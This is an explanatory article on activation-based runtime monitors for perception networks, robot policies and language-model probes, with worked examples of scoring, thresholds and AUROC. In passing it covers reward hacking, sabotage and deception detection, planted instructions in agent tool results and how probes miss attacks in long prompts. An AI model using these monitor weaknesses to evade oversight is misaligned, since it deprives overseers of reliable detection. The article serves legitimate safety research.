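# Activation-based runtime monitors in vehicles, robots and language models

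## What is a white-box runtime monitor?

A white-box runtime monitor is a component that reads the internal state of a neural network while the network is running and raises an alarm when that state looks wrong. Engineers of cars, aircraft and robots build such monitors for perception networks, which turn camera images and other sensor signals into a description of the surroundings, including objects such as pedestrians and runways. Developers of large language models have adopted the idea more recently. They train small classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal state to detect when a user wants help with an attack or when the model itself is misbehaving. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind the probes that Google runs on public versions of its Gemini model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

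During development, engineers compare a perception network's output with hand-drawn labels, but there are no labels on the road, so a car needs a monitor. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) points out that the ground truth, meaning whether an object is really there, is unavailable while the car drives, so no component can directly detect a missed pedestrian or a ghost object. Engineers can look for such errors indirectly by comparing the output with a second sensor, testing it against known physics, checking its consistency from one frame to the next, or examining the network's decision process. The monitor must also work quickly, because at ten frames a second and 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers 2.8 metres between images, and every frame that passes before the alarm leaves less road for braking.

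A person can often judge whether an exchange with a language model is harmful by reading it, but there are far too many exchanges to read. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) put the traffic through the company's model interfaces for outside software at about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) put it at nearly 32 billion by late October. If a token is roughly three quarters of a word, keeping up with that would take close to 100 million people reading 250 words a minute without pause. A second language model could do the reading instead, but Kramár and colleagues estimate that one of comparable ability could double the cost of the service. Developers also cannot rely on training the model to refuse harmful requests, because current training methods do not hold up well enough against determined users.

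Engineers have already studied how often monitors in vehicles and robots raise false alarms, which failures they miss, and how well they withstand noise and attack. Which of those findings also hold for language models, and when does reading a network's internal state fail even if the monitor is well built?

### Layers, tokens and activations

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. The first layer takes the input as a list of numbers and computes a new list, and each later layer does the same with the previous layer's list. The last layer's list is the output. For a network with layers f_1, …, f_L and an input x, the output is f_L(… f_2(f_1(x))). Each number in a layer's list comes from one neuron, which multiplies the incoming numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results. In a common design, the neuron then replaces a negative sum with zero.

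Suppose a layer has two neurons and receives the numbers 1 and 2. A neuron with weights 0.5 and −1 computes 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, which becomes 0. A neuron with weights 1 and 1 computes 1 + 2 = 3. The layer's activation for this input is the list (0, 3). Layers in practical networks have hundreds or thousands of neurons, so their activations are long lists of numbers, or vectors. The later the layer, the more its activation reflects an interpretation of the input rather than the raw data. The choice of layer therefore affects what a monitor can detect. Kramár and colleagues use a layer from the middle of the model.

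A perception network processes an image in one pass and produces one activation vector per layer. A language model produces one for every token at every layer, so a 1,000-token prompt in a 40-layer model yields 40,000 vectors. Even a monitor that reads a single layer can have a great many to process. The long prompts on which Kramár and colleagues tested their probes averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The monitor's designer therefore needs a rule for combining the vectors into one verdict, a problem that hardly arises with single images.

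### Score, threshold and action

A runtime monitor has a score, a threshold and an action. The score is a number computed from the activations, and a higher score means a more suspicious case. Some monitors, here called distribution monitors, measure how far an activation lies from those of normal examples. A probe instead learns its score from labelled examples of what it should and should not flag. When the score passes the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and the system takes the action, also called the fallback. In a vehicle, the fallback may be emergency braking or handing control to the driver, two of the responses described in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024). A language-model service may block the reply.

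Whoever sets the threshold has to decide how much weight to give each kind of error. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. Attacks are very rare in that traffic, and a service that keeps blocking ordinary requests is of little use.

The same three parts also make up a black-box monitor, which reads only the network's inputs and outputs. Examples include a check that rejects camera images of abnormal brightness and a guard model, which is a language model that judges whether a conversation is safe. A white-box monitor can also read the activations. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "gray-box" for monitors that may read a network's internals but may not retrain it. Most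 monitors that language-model researchers call white-box fit that description.

Black-box checks have known weaknesses in perception. A check on the input doesn't depend on which network will process it, yet Ferreira and colleagues note that two networks trained on the same images can behave differently on a new one. A check on the output can miss errors because networks can be wrong and highly confident. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and gave them 10,000 pictures of clothing. For around 4,000 of the pictures, the output was a digit with a probability above 95%.

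For language models, the argument rests more on computation and timing. The model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), a study of models that game the measure used to score them, notes that an activation monitor can raise an alarm before the user sees any text, whereas a judge model that reads outputs needs a complete response. The study recommends using both, with the judge for later checks.

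The benefit of white-box access is limited in principle. The network computes each activation from its input by a fixed rule, so the activation contains no information about the case that the full input lacks. Gao (2026) concludes in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that an ideal reader of everything the model received would do at least as well as any monitor of activations. Real readers fall short of that ideal, so a probe may well detect something that a practical text classifier misses. The "black-to-white boost" is researchers' term for how much a monitor improves when it receives probe scores in addition to the text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reviews several lines of research on monitoring internal state and concludes that white-box access helped less than hoped wherever the transcript was already enough to determine the answer.

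Many monitors, especially in vehicles, distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. An input is in-distribution if it resembles the data on which the network was trained, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. For example, a pedestrian detector trained only on summer scenes may encounter people in winter coats, or a network with no category for dogs may encounter a dog crossing the road. Similar problems occur with text. Kramár and colleagues found that several kinds of probe trained on short prompts did badly on very long ones. It is less clear how different an input must be to count as OOD, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that machine-learning researchers define the term ambiguously. An OOD input may still lie within a system's operational design domain (ODD), the written conditions under which the system should work. It is also not necessarily out-of-model-scope (OMS),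 the term for an input on which the particular model gives a wrong output.

### How to measure a monitor

Suppose a monitor scores 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are bad, such as images that the network misreads or requests for help with an attack. Its detection rate, the share of bad inputs that it flags, is 90%. Its false alarm rate, the share of harmless inputs that it flags, is 1%. Many papers call the detection rate "recall" or the "true positive rate", and the false alarm rate the "false positive rate".

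| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad inputs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless inputs | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

Of the 189 alarms, 90 are correct. This share, about 48%, is the monitor's precision. More than half the alarms are false even though the monitor flags only 1% of harmless inputs, because there are 99 harmless inputs for every bad one. If bad inputs were rarer and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, precision would be lower.

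Accuracy, the share of all inputs that a monitor classifies correctly, is a poor measure here. The monitor in the table has an accuracy of 98.9%, slightly below the 99% that a monitor would reach by never raising an alarm. Ferreira and colleagues warn that accuracy can mislead whenever one kind of input greatly outnumbers the other.

All these figures depend on the threshold. A lower threshold raises the detection rate and the false alarm rate together, and a higher one reduces both. To compare monitors without settling on a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold, but the area under it has a simpler meaning. Draw one bad input and one harmless input at random. The AUROC is the chance that the bad one has the higher score,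 with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = P(bad score > harmless score) + ½ P(bad score = harmless score)

A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every bad input outranks every harmless one.

AUROC averages over all such pairs, so a monitor can have a high AUROC and still be useless as an alarm. Suppose that, of the same 10,000 inputs, 700 harmless ones score higher than all 100 bad ones, and the other 9,200 harmless ones score lower. Each bad input outranks 9,200 of the 9,900 harmless ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.93. But a threshold low enough to flag even one bad input also flags those 700 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 7%. An operator who can tolerate a rate of only 1%, or even 5%, would detect none of the bad inputs.

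Gao found a similar gap in practice using AgentDojo, a test environment in which the tool results an AI agent receives contain planted instructions. The monitor read the agent's activations to predict whether the agent would carry out the planted instruction, and its AUROC over single runs was 0.92. Gao then set a threshold on separate cases, aiming for at most 5% false alarms, and tested it on cases that the agent had attempted up to ten times each. No score in the test exceeded the threshold, so the monitor raised no false alarms but also detected none of the 38 cases with at least one unsafe attempt. The sample is small, and the AUROC refers to single runs while the detection rate refers to whole cases, but an operator could not have predicted this result from the AUROC alone.

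Monitors with similar AUROCs can also perform very differently in use. On a benchmark of high-stakes user requests, Gao compared a simple monitor that used only the words with one that also used the model's activations. Their AUROCs were 0.940 and 0.957. With thresholds set to allow at most 5% false alarms, the words-only monitor detected 38% of the high-stakes requests and the combined monitor detected 64%.

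## How do vehicle and robot monitors read a network's activations?

Most monitors in vehicles and robots are distribution monitors, which engineers build after training the network. They run the training images through the network again, record the activations of one layer and store a summary of them. While the network is in use, the monitor compares each new activation with that summary. The simplest summary lists which neurons were active together. Others record the range of each neuron's values, or how the neurons' values vary together, and can detect unusual activations that a list of active neurons misses.

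Engineers usually choose a layer close to the output because they assume that inputs of the same class, such as cars or pedestrians, produce activations there that are similar to each other and different from those of other classes (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, *Outside the Box*, 2019). The monitor can keep a separate summary of the activations for each class. If a network labels a scooter as a car, the monitor compares the scooter's activation with those of the cars in the training data.

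### On-off patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, reduced each neuron's value to a single bit, which is 1 if the value is above zero and 0 otherwise. For each class, their monitor stores the bit patterns of all the training images that the network classified correctly. When a new image arrives, the monitor raises an alarm if the image's pattern is not among those stored for the predicted class.

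Exact matching would cause many false alarms. In one network for handwritten digits, the monitored layer has 40 neurons, which allows about 1.1 trillion patterns, but the training set has only 60,000 images. The monitor therefore also accepts any pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ bits, where the designer chooses γ. The number of bits in which two patterns differ is called the Hamming distance.

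Suppose a layer has three neurons and every correctly classified stop sign in the training data produced the pattern 001, meaning only the third neuron was active.

| γ | Patterns accepted as a stop sign | Patterns that raise an alarm |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 | 001 | the other seven |
| 1 | 001, 000, 011, 101 | 010, 100, 110, 111 |
| 2 | all except 110 | 110 |
| 3 | all eight | none |

A new image with the activation (1.2, 0, 0.4) has the pattern 101. If the network classifies it as a stop sign, the monitor raises an alarm at γ = 0 but not at γ = 1. At γ = 3, the monitor can never raise an alarm. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka recommend testing the monitor on labelled images that the network did not train on, and increasing γ step by step until most of the images it flags are likely to be misclassified.

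Their digit network misclassified 1.19% of the validation images, or 119 in 10,000. The first three columns of the table below give their results, and the last two are calculated from them. At γ = 0, for instance, the monitor flagged 766 images in 10,000. The network had misclassified 10.70% of these, or 82, which is 69% of its 119 errors. The other 684 were among the 9,881 images it classified correctly, a false alarm rate of 6.9%.

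| γ | Images flagged | Share of flagged images misclassified | Share of all errors flagged | False alarm rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% | 0.4% |

At γ = 2, a flagged image is about 27 times as likely to be misclassified as an average one, but the monitor misses about five in six errors. The best γ depends on the network. With German traffic signs, a monitor for the stop sign alone flagged 32.92% of images at γ = 0 and still flagged 4.58% at γ = 3.

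Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka stored the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compressed graph in which a lookup takes at most one step per neuron. Such graphs become unwieldy beyond about 200 neurons, and sometimes much earlier. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling ran out of memory on a layer of 84. For the traffic signs, the 2018 monitor read only the quarter of that layer's neurons with the most influence on the output. In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues describe a later design that keeps the patterns in a plain table instead, and a graphics processor compares the new pattern with all of them in parallel.

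### Boxes

An on-off pattern discards the size of each value, so a neuron at 0.1 looks the same as a neuron at 500. Henzinger and colleagues instead recorded the smallest and largest value that each neuron took for each class. For each class, these ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron, such as a rectangle for two neurons. The monitor raises an alarm when an activation lies outside the box.

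In the paper's worked example, five training inputs of one class produce the activations (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39). The box runs from 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. If the network assigns a new input with activation (0.10, 0.30) to this class, the monitor raises an alarm because 0.10 is above the first neuron's maximum of 0.04. An on-off monitor would not, because both neurons are also on for two of the training inputs.

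A single box can contain a lot of empty space. If stop signs produce activations near (1, 1) by day and near (5, 5) at night, one box around both groups also contains (1, 5) and (3, 3), which resemble neither. Henzinger and colleagues therefore sort each class's activations into clusters of nearby points and draw a box around each cluster. They stop adding clusters when one more would not make the clusters much tighter. The monitor accepts an activation that lies in any of the predicted class's boxes.

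Boxes need little memory or computation. Each box stores two numbers per neuron, however many training images there are, and checking an input takes two comparisons per neuron. In tests by Henzinger and colleagues, boxes took about 2 seconds to monitor 10,000 digits on four layers at once, while on-off patterns took 17 seconds on one layer. "Octagons", tighter shapes that also limit pairs of neurons, took 121 seconds on one layer, yet they detected fewer new inputs and raised more false alarms than boxes on four layers.

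To test whether their monitor could detect unfamiliar inputs, Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some of the classes in a dataset and then showed them all the classes. When they trained a network on five digits and tested it on all ten, they had to widen the boxes by 9% to eliminate false alarms on the test images. Traffic signs were harder because each class had fewer than 1,000 training images, too few for the boxes to stop growing. For the signs, they used coarser clusters and widened every box by 10%.

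### What an alarm proves

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka call their monitor's set of patterns "sound", a term from formal methods, the field of computer science that proves properties of programs. The set contains every pattern that a correctly classified training image of the class produced, so an alarm proves that no such image produced this pattern or any pattern within distance γ of it. The proof needs no assumption about probabilities, and Cheng and colleagues argued in 2018 that this makes the monitor easier to certify than a statistical detector. Boxes are sound in the same sense, and a later construction for on-off patterns also tolerates small perturbations of the training images.

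The guarantee covers only the training data, however, and a driver wants to know whether the output is wrong. An alarm doesn't prove that it is. In the digit experiment, the network had correctly classified 68% of the flagged images even at γ = 2. Nor does an alarm prove that the input is unusual, since every image in that experiment was an ordinary handwritten digit. The monitor can also miss errors. Even at γ = 0, the strictest setting, it raised no alarm for 31% of the network's errors, because their activation patterns matched ones it had stored for the wrong class.

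Henzinger and colleagues call a set of boxes "converged" if no further input of a known class would enlarge it. They prove that when a converged monitor raises an alarm, the input does not belong to the predicted class. This follows almost directly from the definition, but convergence is hard to achieve. For stop signs, for example, an engineer would have to know the activations produced by every stop sign a car could encounter. They simulated convergence by adding the known classes' test images to the monitor's data. This necessarily removed the false alarms, because a box monitor never rejects a correctly classified input used to build it.

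### Gaussian ranges

Because a box must contain all its training data, one unusual image can stretch a range so far that the monitor accepts almost anything. *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative that ignores such outliers. For each neuron and class, the monitor computes the mean and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, and accepts values within about two standard deviations of the mean. If the values follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, this range holds about 95% of them.

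Such a monitor counts how many neurons are in range and raises an alarm only if too few are. Requiring every neuron to be in range would cause too many false alarms. With 64 independent neurons, each in range 95% of the time, all 64 would be in range for only about 4% of normal inputs (0.95 to the power 64).

In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues caution against assuming that a neuron's values follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. They recommend Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. In a Gaussian distribution, 99.7% of values lie within three standard deviations of the mean. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only 88.9%, so a single neuron could leave that range up to about 11% of the time on ordinary inputs.

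Hashemi and colleagues combined the Gaussian ranges with the box monitor's clusters, giving each cluster its own ranges. They set the thresholds to allow alarms on about 10% of correctly classified images and measured how many of the network's mistakes the monitor flagged. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the monitor without clusters flagged 5.2% of the misclassified test images, which is worse than flagging one image in ten at random. With three clusters per class, it flagged 21.7%. On German traffic signs, clusters raised the share of mistakes flagged from 21.7% to 49.9%.

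In tests by Hashemi and colleagues, detection depended more on which values the monitor read than on how many neurons it covered. They monitored each neuron's weighted sum before negative sums became zero. Reading a quarter of the neurons instead of all of them reduced the share of misclassified photographs flagged only from 21.7% to 19.6%. When they monitored the same layer's final values instead, the best version of the clustered monitor flagged only 1.6%.

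All these monitors depend on the network assigning one class to each image. A car's camera image may contain dozens of objects, and a pedestrian may occupy only a small corner of it. If engineers recorded ranges for images with pedestrians, most neurons would reflect the rest of the street. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2022), in *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, therefore dropped the classes and computed one range per neuron from 500 street images. Their score for a new image is the share of neurons out of range. They also scored another 100 normal images, and the monitor raises an alarm when at most 5% of those scored as high as the new image or higher.

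Researchers tested this monitor on PolyYolo, a network that finds and labels objects, trained on a collection of street scenes called Cityscapes. Reading the last layer before the output, the monitor flagged 3 of 100 new Cityscapes images and all 100 images from each of two other driving datasets. One of these, KITTI, was also recorded from a car in a German city, so the monitor may have been reacting more to the change of camera than to the change of scene. The study does not report whether PolyYolo did worse on KITTI. When the researchers added faint noise to the Cityscapes images, PolyYolo found far fewer objects, but the monitor flagged only 7 of 100. It flagged 91 when they doubled the noise variance.

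### Mahalanobis distance

Ranges treat each neuron separately, so they can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. If two neurons almost always rise and fall together, an input that makes one high and the other low is suspicious, even though each value is common. Clusters help only if the unusual combination falls between them. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for such relationships directly.

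Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied it to image classifiers. Let f(x) be the activation for an input x, and let μ_c be the average activation of the training images in class c. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each neuron varies around its class average and how strongly each pair of neurons varies together:

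Σ = (1/N) · sum over all N training images of (f(x_i) − μ_c)(f(x_i) − μ_c)ᵀ,

where c is the class of image i. The monitor's score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

D²(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

For a single neuron, D is the number of standard deviations between its activation and the mean. For several neurons, the inverse covariance matrix Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to deviations in directions where normal activations vary more.

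Take one class and two neurons, each with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between them. If u and v are the differences of the two values from 5, the formula becomes

D² = (u² − 1.6uv + v²) / 0.36.

| Activation | Ordinary distance from the mean | D² | Share of normal activations with a larger D² |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| (7, 7) | 2.83 | 4.4 | 11% |
| (6, 4) | 1.41 | 10 | 0.7% |

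The last column assumes that normal activations are Gaussian. The point (6, 4) is half as far from the mean as (7, 7) by ordinary distance, but it is much more anomalous because the neurons have moved in opposite directions. A monitor that checked each neuron separately would accept (6, 4), because both values are only one standard deviation from the mean.

Lee and colleagues used one covariance matrix, Σ, for all classes. If each class's activations are Gaussian with the same covariance, the class probabilities have the same form as an ordinary classifier's output, which makes the assumption plausible but does not prove it. For a layer of 512 neurons, Σ has 262,144 entries, compared with 1,024 numbers for a box.

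In one test, Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and then showed it photographs of house numbers. They set the threshold so that 5% of normal images raised an alarm. A monitor that used only the network's highest output probability detected 32.5% of the house numbers, and the plain Mahalanobis score detected 54.5%. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.94, another case of a high AUROC with a modest detection rate.

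Two additions raised detection to 96.4%. Before scoring an image, the monitor changes its pixels slightly in the direction that reduces the distance, which separates normal and unfamiliar images more clearly. It also combines scores from several layers, with a weight for each. But Lee and colleagues chose the weights and the size of the pixel change using 1,000 normal images and 1,000 images of house numbers, so the monitor was tuned on examples of what it was meant to detect. When they replaced the house numbers with deliberately distorted training images, detection fell to 75.8%. For a network trained on 100 classes of photographs, the same replacement lowered detection from 91.9% to 41.9%. The lower figures are the better guide for an engineer who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs to expect.

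### Monitors for robot policies

A robot policy is a network that chooses actions. Many recent ones are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the pot on the stove", and produce a short sequence of movements. These models don't predict a class that a monitor could use to select a summary. A robot can also complete a task despite one strange moment, so researchers usually judge a monitor on whole attempts, or runs, each of which ends in success or failure.

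*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Mahalanobis distance to robot policies that plan several movements at a time. These policies have a separate activation for each movement, so the monitor keeps a mean and a covariance matrix for every position in the plan and uses the largest distance as its score. The policies also start from random noise, which would change the activations even if the scene stayed the same, so the monitor always computes them from the same noise sample. It needs no examples of failure, which are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect.

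Seligmann and colleagues paired this score with a black-box check that compares consecutive plans. The robot carries out only the first part of each plan before making a new one, so the plans overlap. If they repeatedly give different movements for the same moment, the policy is probably failing. The full monitor raises an alarm when either score passes its threshold, and it added only 1% to 2% to the time the policy needs to choose its movements.

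The distance worked better when a robot endlessly repeated a failed movement or fell back on a default action that did not suit the scene, while the overlap check worked better when the robot jerked. Seligmann and colleagues measured accuracy as the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all detection rates and has a maximum of 1. On a large simulated benchmark, the overlap check averaged 0.96 for one policy and 0.75 for another, compared with 0.87 and 0.64 for the distance. Combining the two scores was no more accurate than using the overlap check alone, but it gave earlier warnings for the first policy. Both scores can miss a robot that moves smoothly but does not follow its instruction, because its activations and plans may look normal.

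A monitor can also learn from failures. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) argue that treating every new task as a failure would be too strict, because a general-purpose robot will often face new tasks. When they plotted the last-layer activations of one policy, failing runs from different tasks clustered in the same region. One run began outside this region and entered it when the robot dropped a pot.

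SAFE is a small classifier that reads those activations. In its simpler version, a network of one or two layers converts the activation at each step into a number between 0 and 1, and the monitor adds up these numbers during the run. Gu and colleagues trained it on successful and failed runs of several tasks. They labelled only the outcome of each run, so nobody had to mark when a run went wrong. After an alarm, the robot can stop, backtrack or ask for help.

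SAFE learns from labelled examples, so it is much more like a probe than a box or an on-off monitor, and an activation far from the training data may not raise SAFE's score. Gu and colleagues took the approach from work on language models, in which researchers had trained classifiers on activations to detect false statements.

On tasks absent from its training data, the simpler version of SAFE had an average AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for a Mahalanobis score. That score also used failed runs, subtracting the distance to them from the distance to successful runs. On familiar tasks the two were almost level, at 0.81 and 0.80, which suggests that the classifier's advantage is that it generalizes better to new tasks. However, the results behind these averages varied widely.

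| Policy and benchmark, new tasks only | SAFE, simpler version | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.85 | 0.53 |

The Mahalanobis score was slightly better in two of the four settings. SAFE's largest lead was on SimplerEnv, but Gu and colleagues measured it on only one unseen task for each of two robots.

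*ActProbe* (2026) questions whether a robot monitor needs activations. It describes a detector that reads only the movements a policy produces. Early in a run on new tasks, the detector's average AUROC was 9.0% higher than that of SAFE's simpler version. The paper attributes the difference to overfitting, meaning that classifiers trained on activations learn details of their training tasks that do not apply to others. SAFE's own results partly support this explanation, since its AUROC fell from 0.90 on familiar tasks to 0.80 on new ones with π0-FAST, but did not fall with OpenVLA.

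A robot's movements reveal less than its network's activations about why a run fails. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) use activations to diagnose failures as well as detect them. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each activation down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. To work out what a feature represents, they compare its activity with the robot's position, movement and surroundings, and change its strength to see how the robot's actions change. Their monitor learns from successful and failed runs which patterns of feature activity precede a failure, so an alarm can also indicate which features were involved.

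## How do probes on language models work, and how do they differ from those monitors?

A probe is trained on labelled examples to find the direction that best separates the activations of harmful examples from those of harmless ones. It then measures how far a new activation lies along that direction, whereas a distribution monitor measures how far the activation lies from normal ones in any direction.

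### Labelled texts

Attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, so developers often have language models write the training texts. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained probes on about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to obtain instructions for building biological weapons. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the prompts from a description of permitted and forbidden content. To vary the prompts, the researchers translated them, put them into cipher or wrapped them in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.

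The harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones. If every training text about hacking were an attack, a probe could do well by flagging the topic alone. Kramár and colleagues therefore included harmless requests that look like attacks, such as a request to explain how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017.

A probe can also rely too heavily on single words. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. When they asked GPT-4o for examples, it overused certain words to signal high or low stakes. They then had it invent situations before writing messages about them, and removed messages that a simple word-counting classifier could label from a few telltale words. This did not completely solve the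 problem. The finished probe flagged a message from someone who had gone through an emergency exit to collect a food delivery, but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

### From activations to a score

The developer runs each text through the language model and records the activation of every token at a chosen layer. The simplest probe, a linear probe, multiplies each number in a token's activation by its own weight and adds up the results to get the token's score. Suppose activations have only two numbers and the weights are w = (2, −1). A token with activation x = (3, 1) scores w·x = 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, and a token with activation (0, 1) scores −1.

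For a text S with n tokens, the mean linear probe averages these scores:

f(S) = (1/n) · (w·x_1 + w·x_2 + … + w·x_n).

The probe then adds a constant b and converts the result into a number between 0 and 1:

p = σ(f(S) + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A score of 5 becomes 0.99 and a score of −1 becomes 0.27, if b is zero. Training looks for the w and b that bring p close to 1 for harmful texts and close to 0 for harmless ones. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy, which for a text with label ℓ (1 if harmful, 0 if harmless) is

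loss = −ℓ · log p − (1 − ℓ) · log(1 − p).

A harmful text with p = 0.99 adds 0.01 to the total, whereas one with p = 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes count most. Training changes only w and b and leaves the language model unchanged.

Finally, the developer picks a threshold using labelled texts that were not used in training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), for instance, describes a probe whose threshold allows false alarms on 5% of such texts.

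The linear probe is a close relative of the Mahalanobis distance. Suppose harmful and harmless activations both follow Gaussian distributions, with averages μ_1 and μ_0 and the same covariance matrix Σ. Take an activation's squared Mahalanobis distance from the harmless average and subtract its squared distance from the harmful average. The terms that are quadratic in x cancel, which leaves

2(μ_1 − μ_0)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ x + a constant.

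This is the score of a linear probe with weights proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ_1 − μ_0). Under these assumptions, the best linear probe compares the distances to two groups, whereas a distribution monitor uses only the distance to normal examples.

The two methods' results differ most for activations that resemble neither group. With the weights above, the probe gives the activation (0, 50) a score of −50, far safer than an ordinary harmless token's −1, even if no training text produced anything like it. A distribution monitor would raise an alarm for such an activation. But it could easily miss a harmful request in everyday language, because the request's activation may be unremarkable overall and differ from harmless ones mainly in the direction that the probe measures.

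Developers usually choose the layer by trial. McKenzie and colleagues tested the layers of an 80-layer model on held-out training texts and chose layer 31. Others use several layers at once. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) joined the activations of all layers into one vector for each token, which worked better than any smaller selection they tried.

Many probes are nonlinear. They pass each activation through a small neural network before scoring it, which lets them respond to combinations of numbers. The largest probe in *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of how to detect sabotage and deception, is a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. It combines information across tokens and layers.

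### One score from many tokens

A mean works well when the whole text is about the harmful subject, but a short harmful passage can vanish in a long text. Take a 1,000-token text in which ten adjacent tokens score 5 and the other 990 score −1. The mean is

(10 × 5 − 990 × 1) / 1,000 = −0.94,

barely above the −1 of a text with no harmful passage at all. A threshold low enough to flag the first text would probably flag a great many harmless ones too. In tests by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, a mean probe detected harmful prompts less well than the smallest separate language model they tried, which needed only 0.6% of the main model's computation.

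An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others. It has two learned vectors: v determines a token's score and q determines its weight. If y_j is the activation of token j after it has passed through a small network, the probe computes

f(S) = Σ_j exp(q·y_j) (v·y_j) / Σ_j exp(q·y_j).

This is a weighted average of the token scores. Kramár and colleagues use probes with several such pairs of vectors, called heads, and add up the heads' results.

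An attention probe can also err by giving most of the weight to the wrong words. McKenzie and colleagues examined how their probe handled two messages. In one, "money" and "launder" had both high scores and high weights, and the probe flagged the message. In the other, "jammer" had a high score, but most of the weight fell on the innocuous words "research" and "purposes", and the probe did not flag the message.

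Another approach is to look for the worst passage. The probe averages the scores in every window of m consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. McKenzie and colleagues introduced this rule for probes, with windows of 40 tokens and equal weights. The version that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests combines it with attention. For the window that ends at token t, it computes

v̄_t = Σ_j α_j v_j / Σ_j α_j, with j running from t − m + 1 to t,

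where v_j is the score of token j and α_j is its attention weight. The final score is the largest v̄_t in the text, and m is 10 by default.

In the example, the best ten-token window contains exactly the ten harmful tokens, so it scores 5. The table also covers the same ten tokens in a text of 100,000 tokens. The attention probe in this example has one head, in which a token's weight is e to the power of its score.

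| Rule | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean | −0.94 | −1.00 |
| Attention | 3.82 | −0.77 |
| Highest ten-token mean | 5 | 5 |

Attention reduces the dilution but does not prevent it. Each harmful token has about 400 times the weight of a harmless one, so together the harmful tokens outweigh 990 harmless tokens but not 99,990. Kramár and colleagues saw the same pattern in practice when an attention probe trained on short prompts missed most of the attacks in very long ones.

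The window must also suit the length of the passage. With windows of 40 tokens, the highest-scoring window in the example would contain ten tokens at 5 and thirty at −1, and the score would drop from 5 to 0.5. Shorter windows detect shorter passages, but a few misleading words can then cause a false alarm.

Taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely on longer texts, because they have more windows that could pass the threshold by chance. Suppose each separate ten-token stretch of harmless text has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing the threshold, independently of the others. A text of 1,000 tokens has 100 such stretches and a false alarm rate of about 0.1%. At a million tokens, the rate is 63%. Real stretches of text are not independent, but the example shows why a threshold set on short prompts may fail on long ones even if the probe scores every passage equally well.

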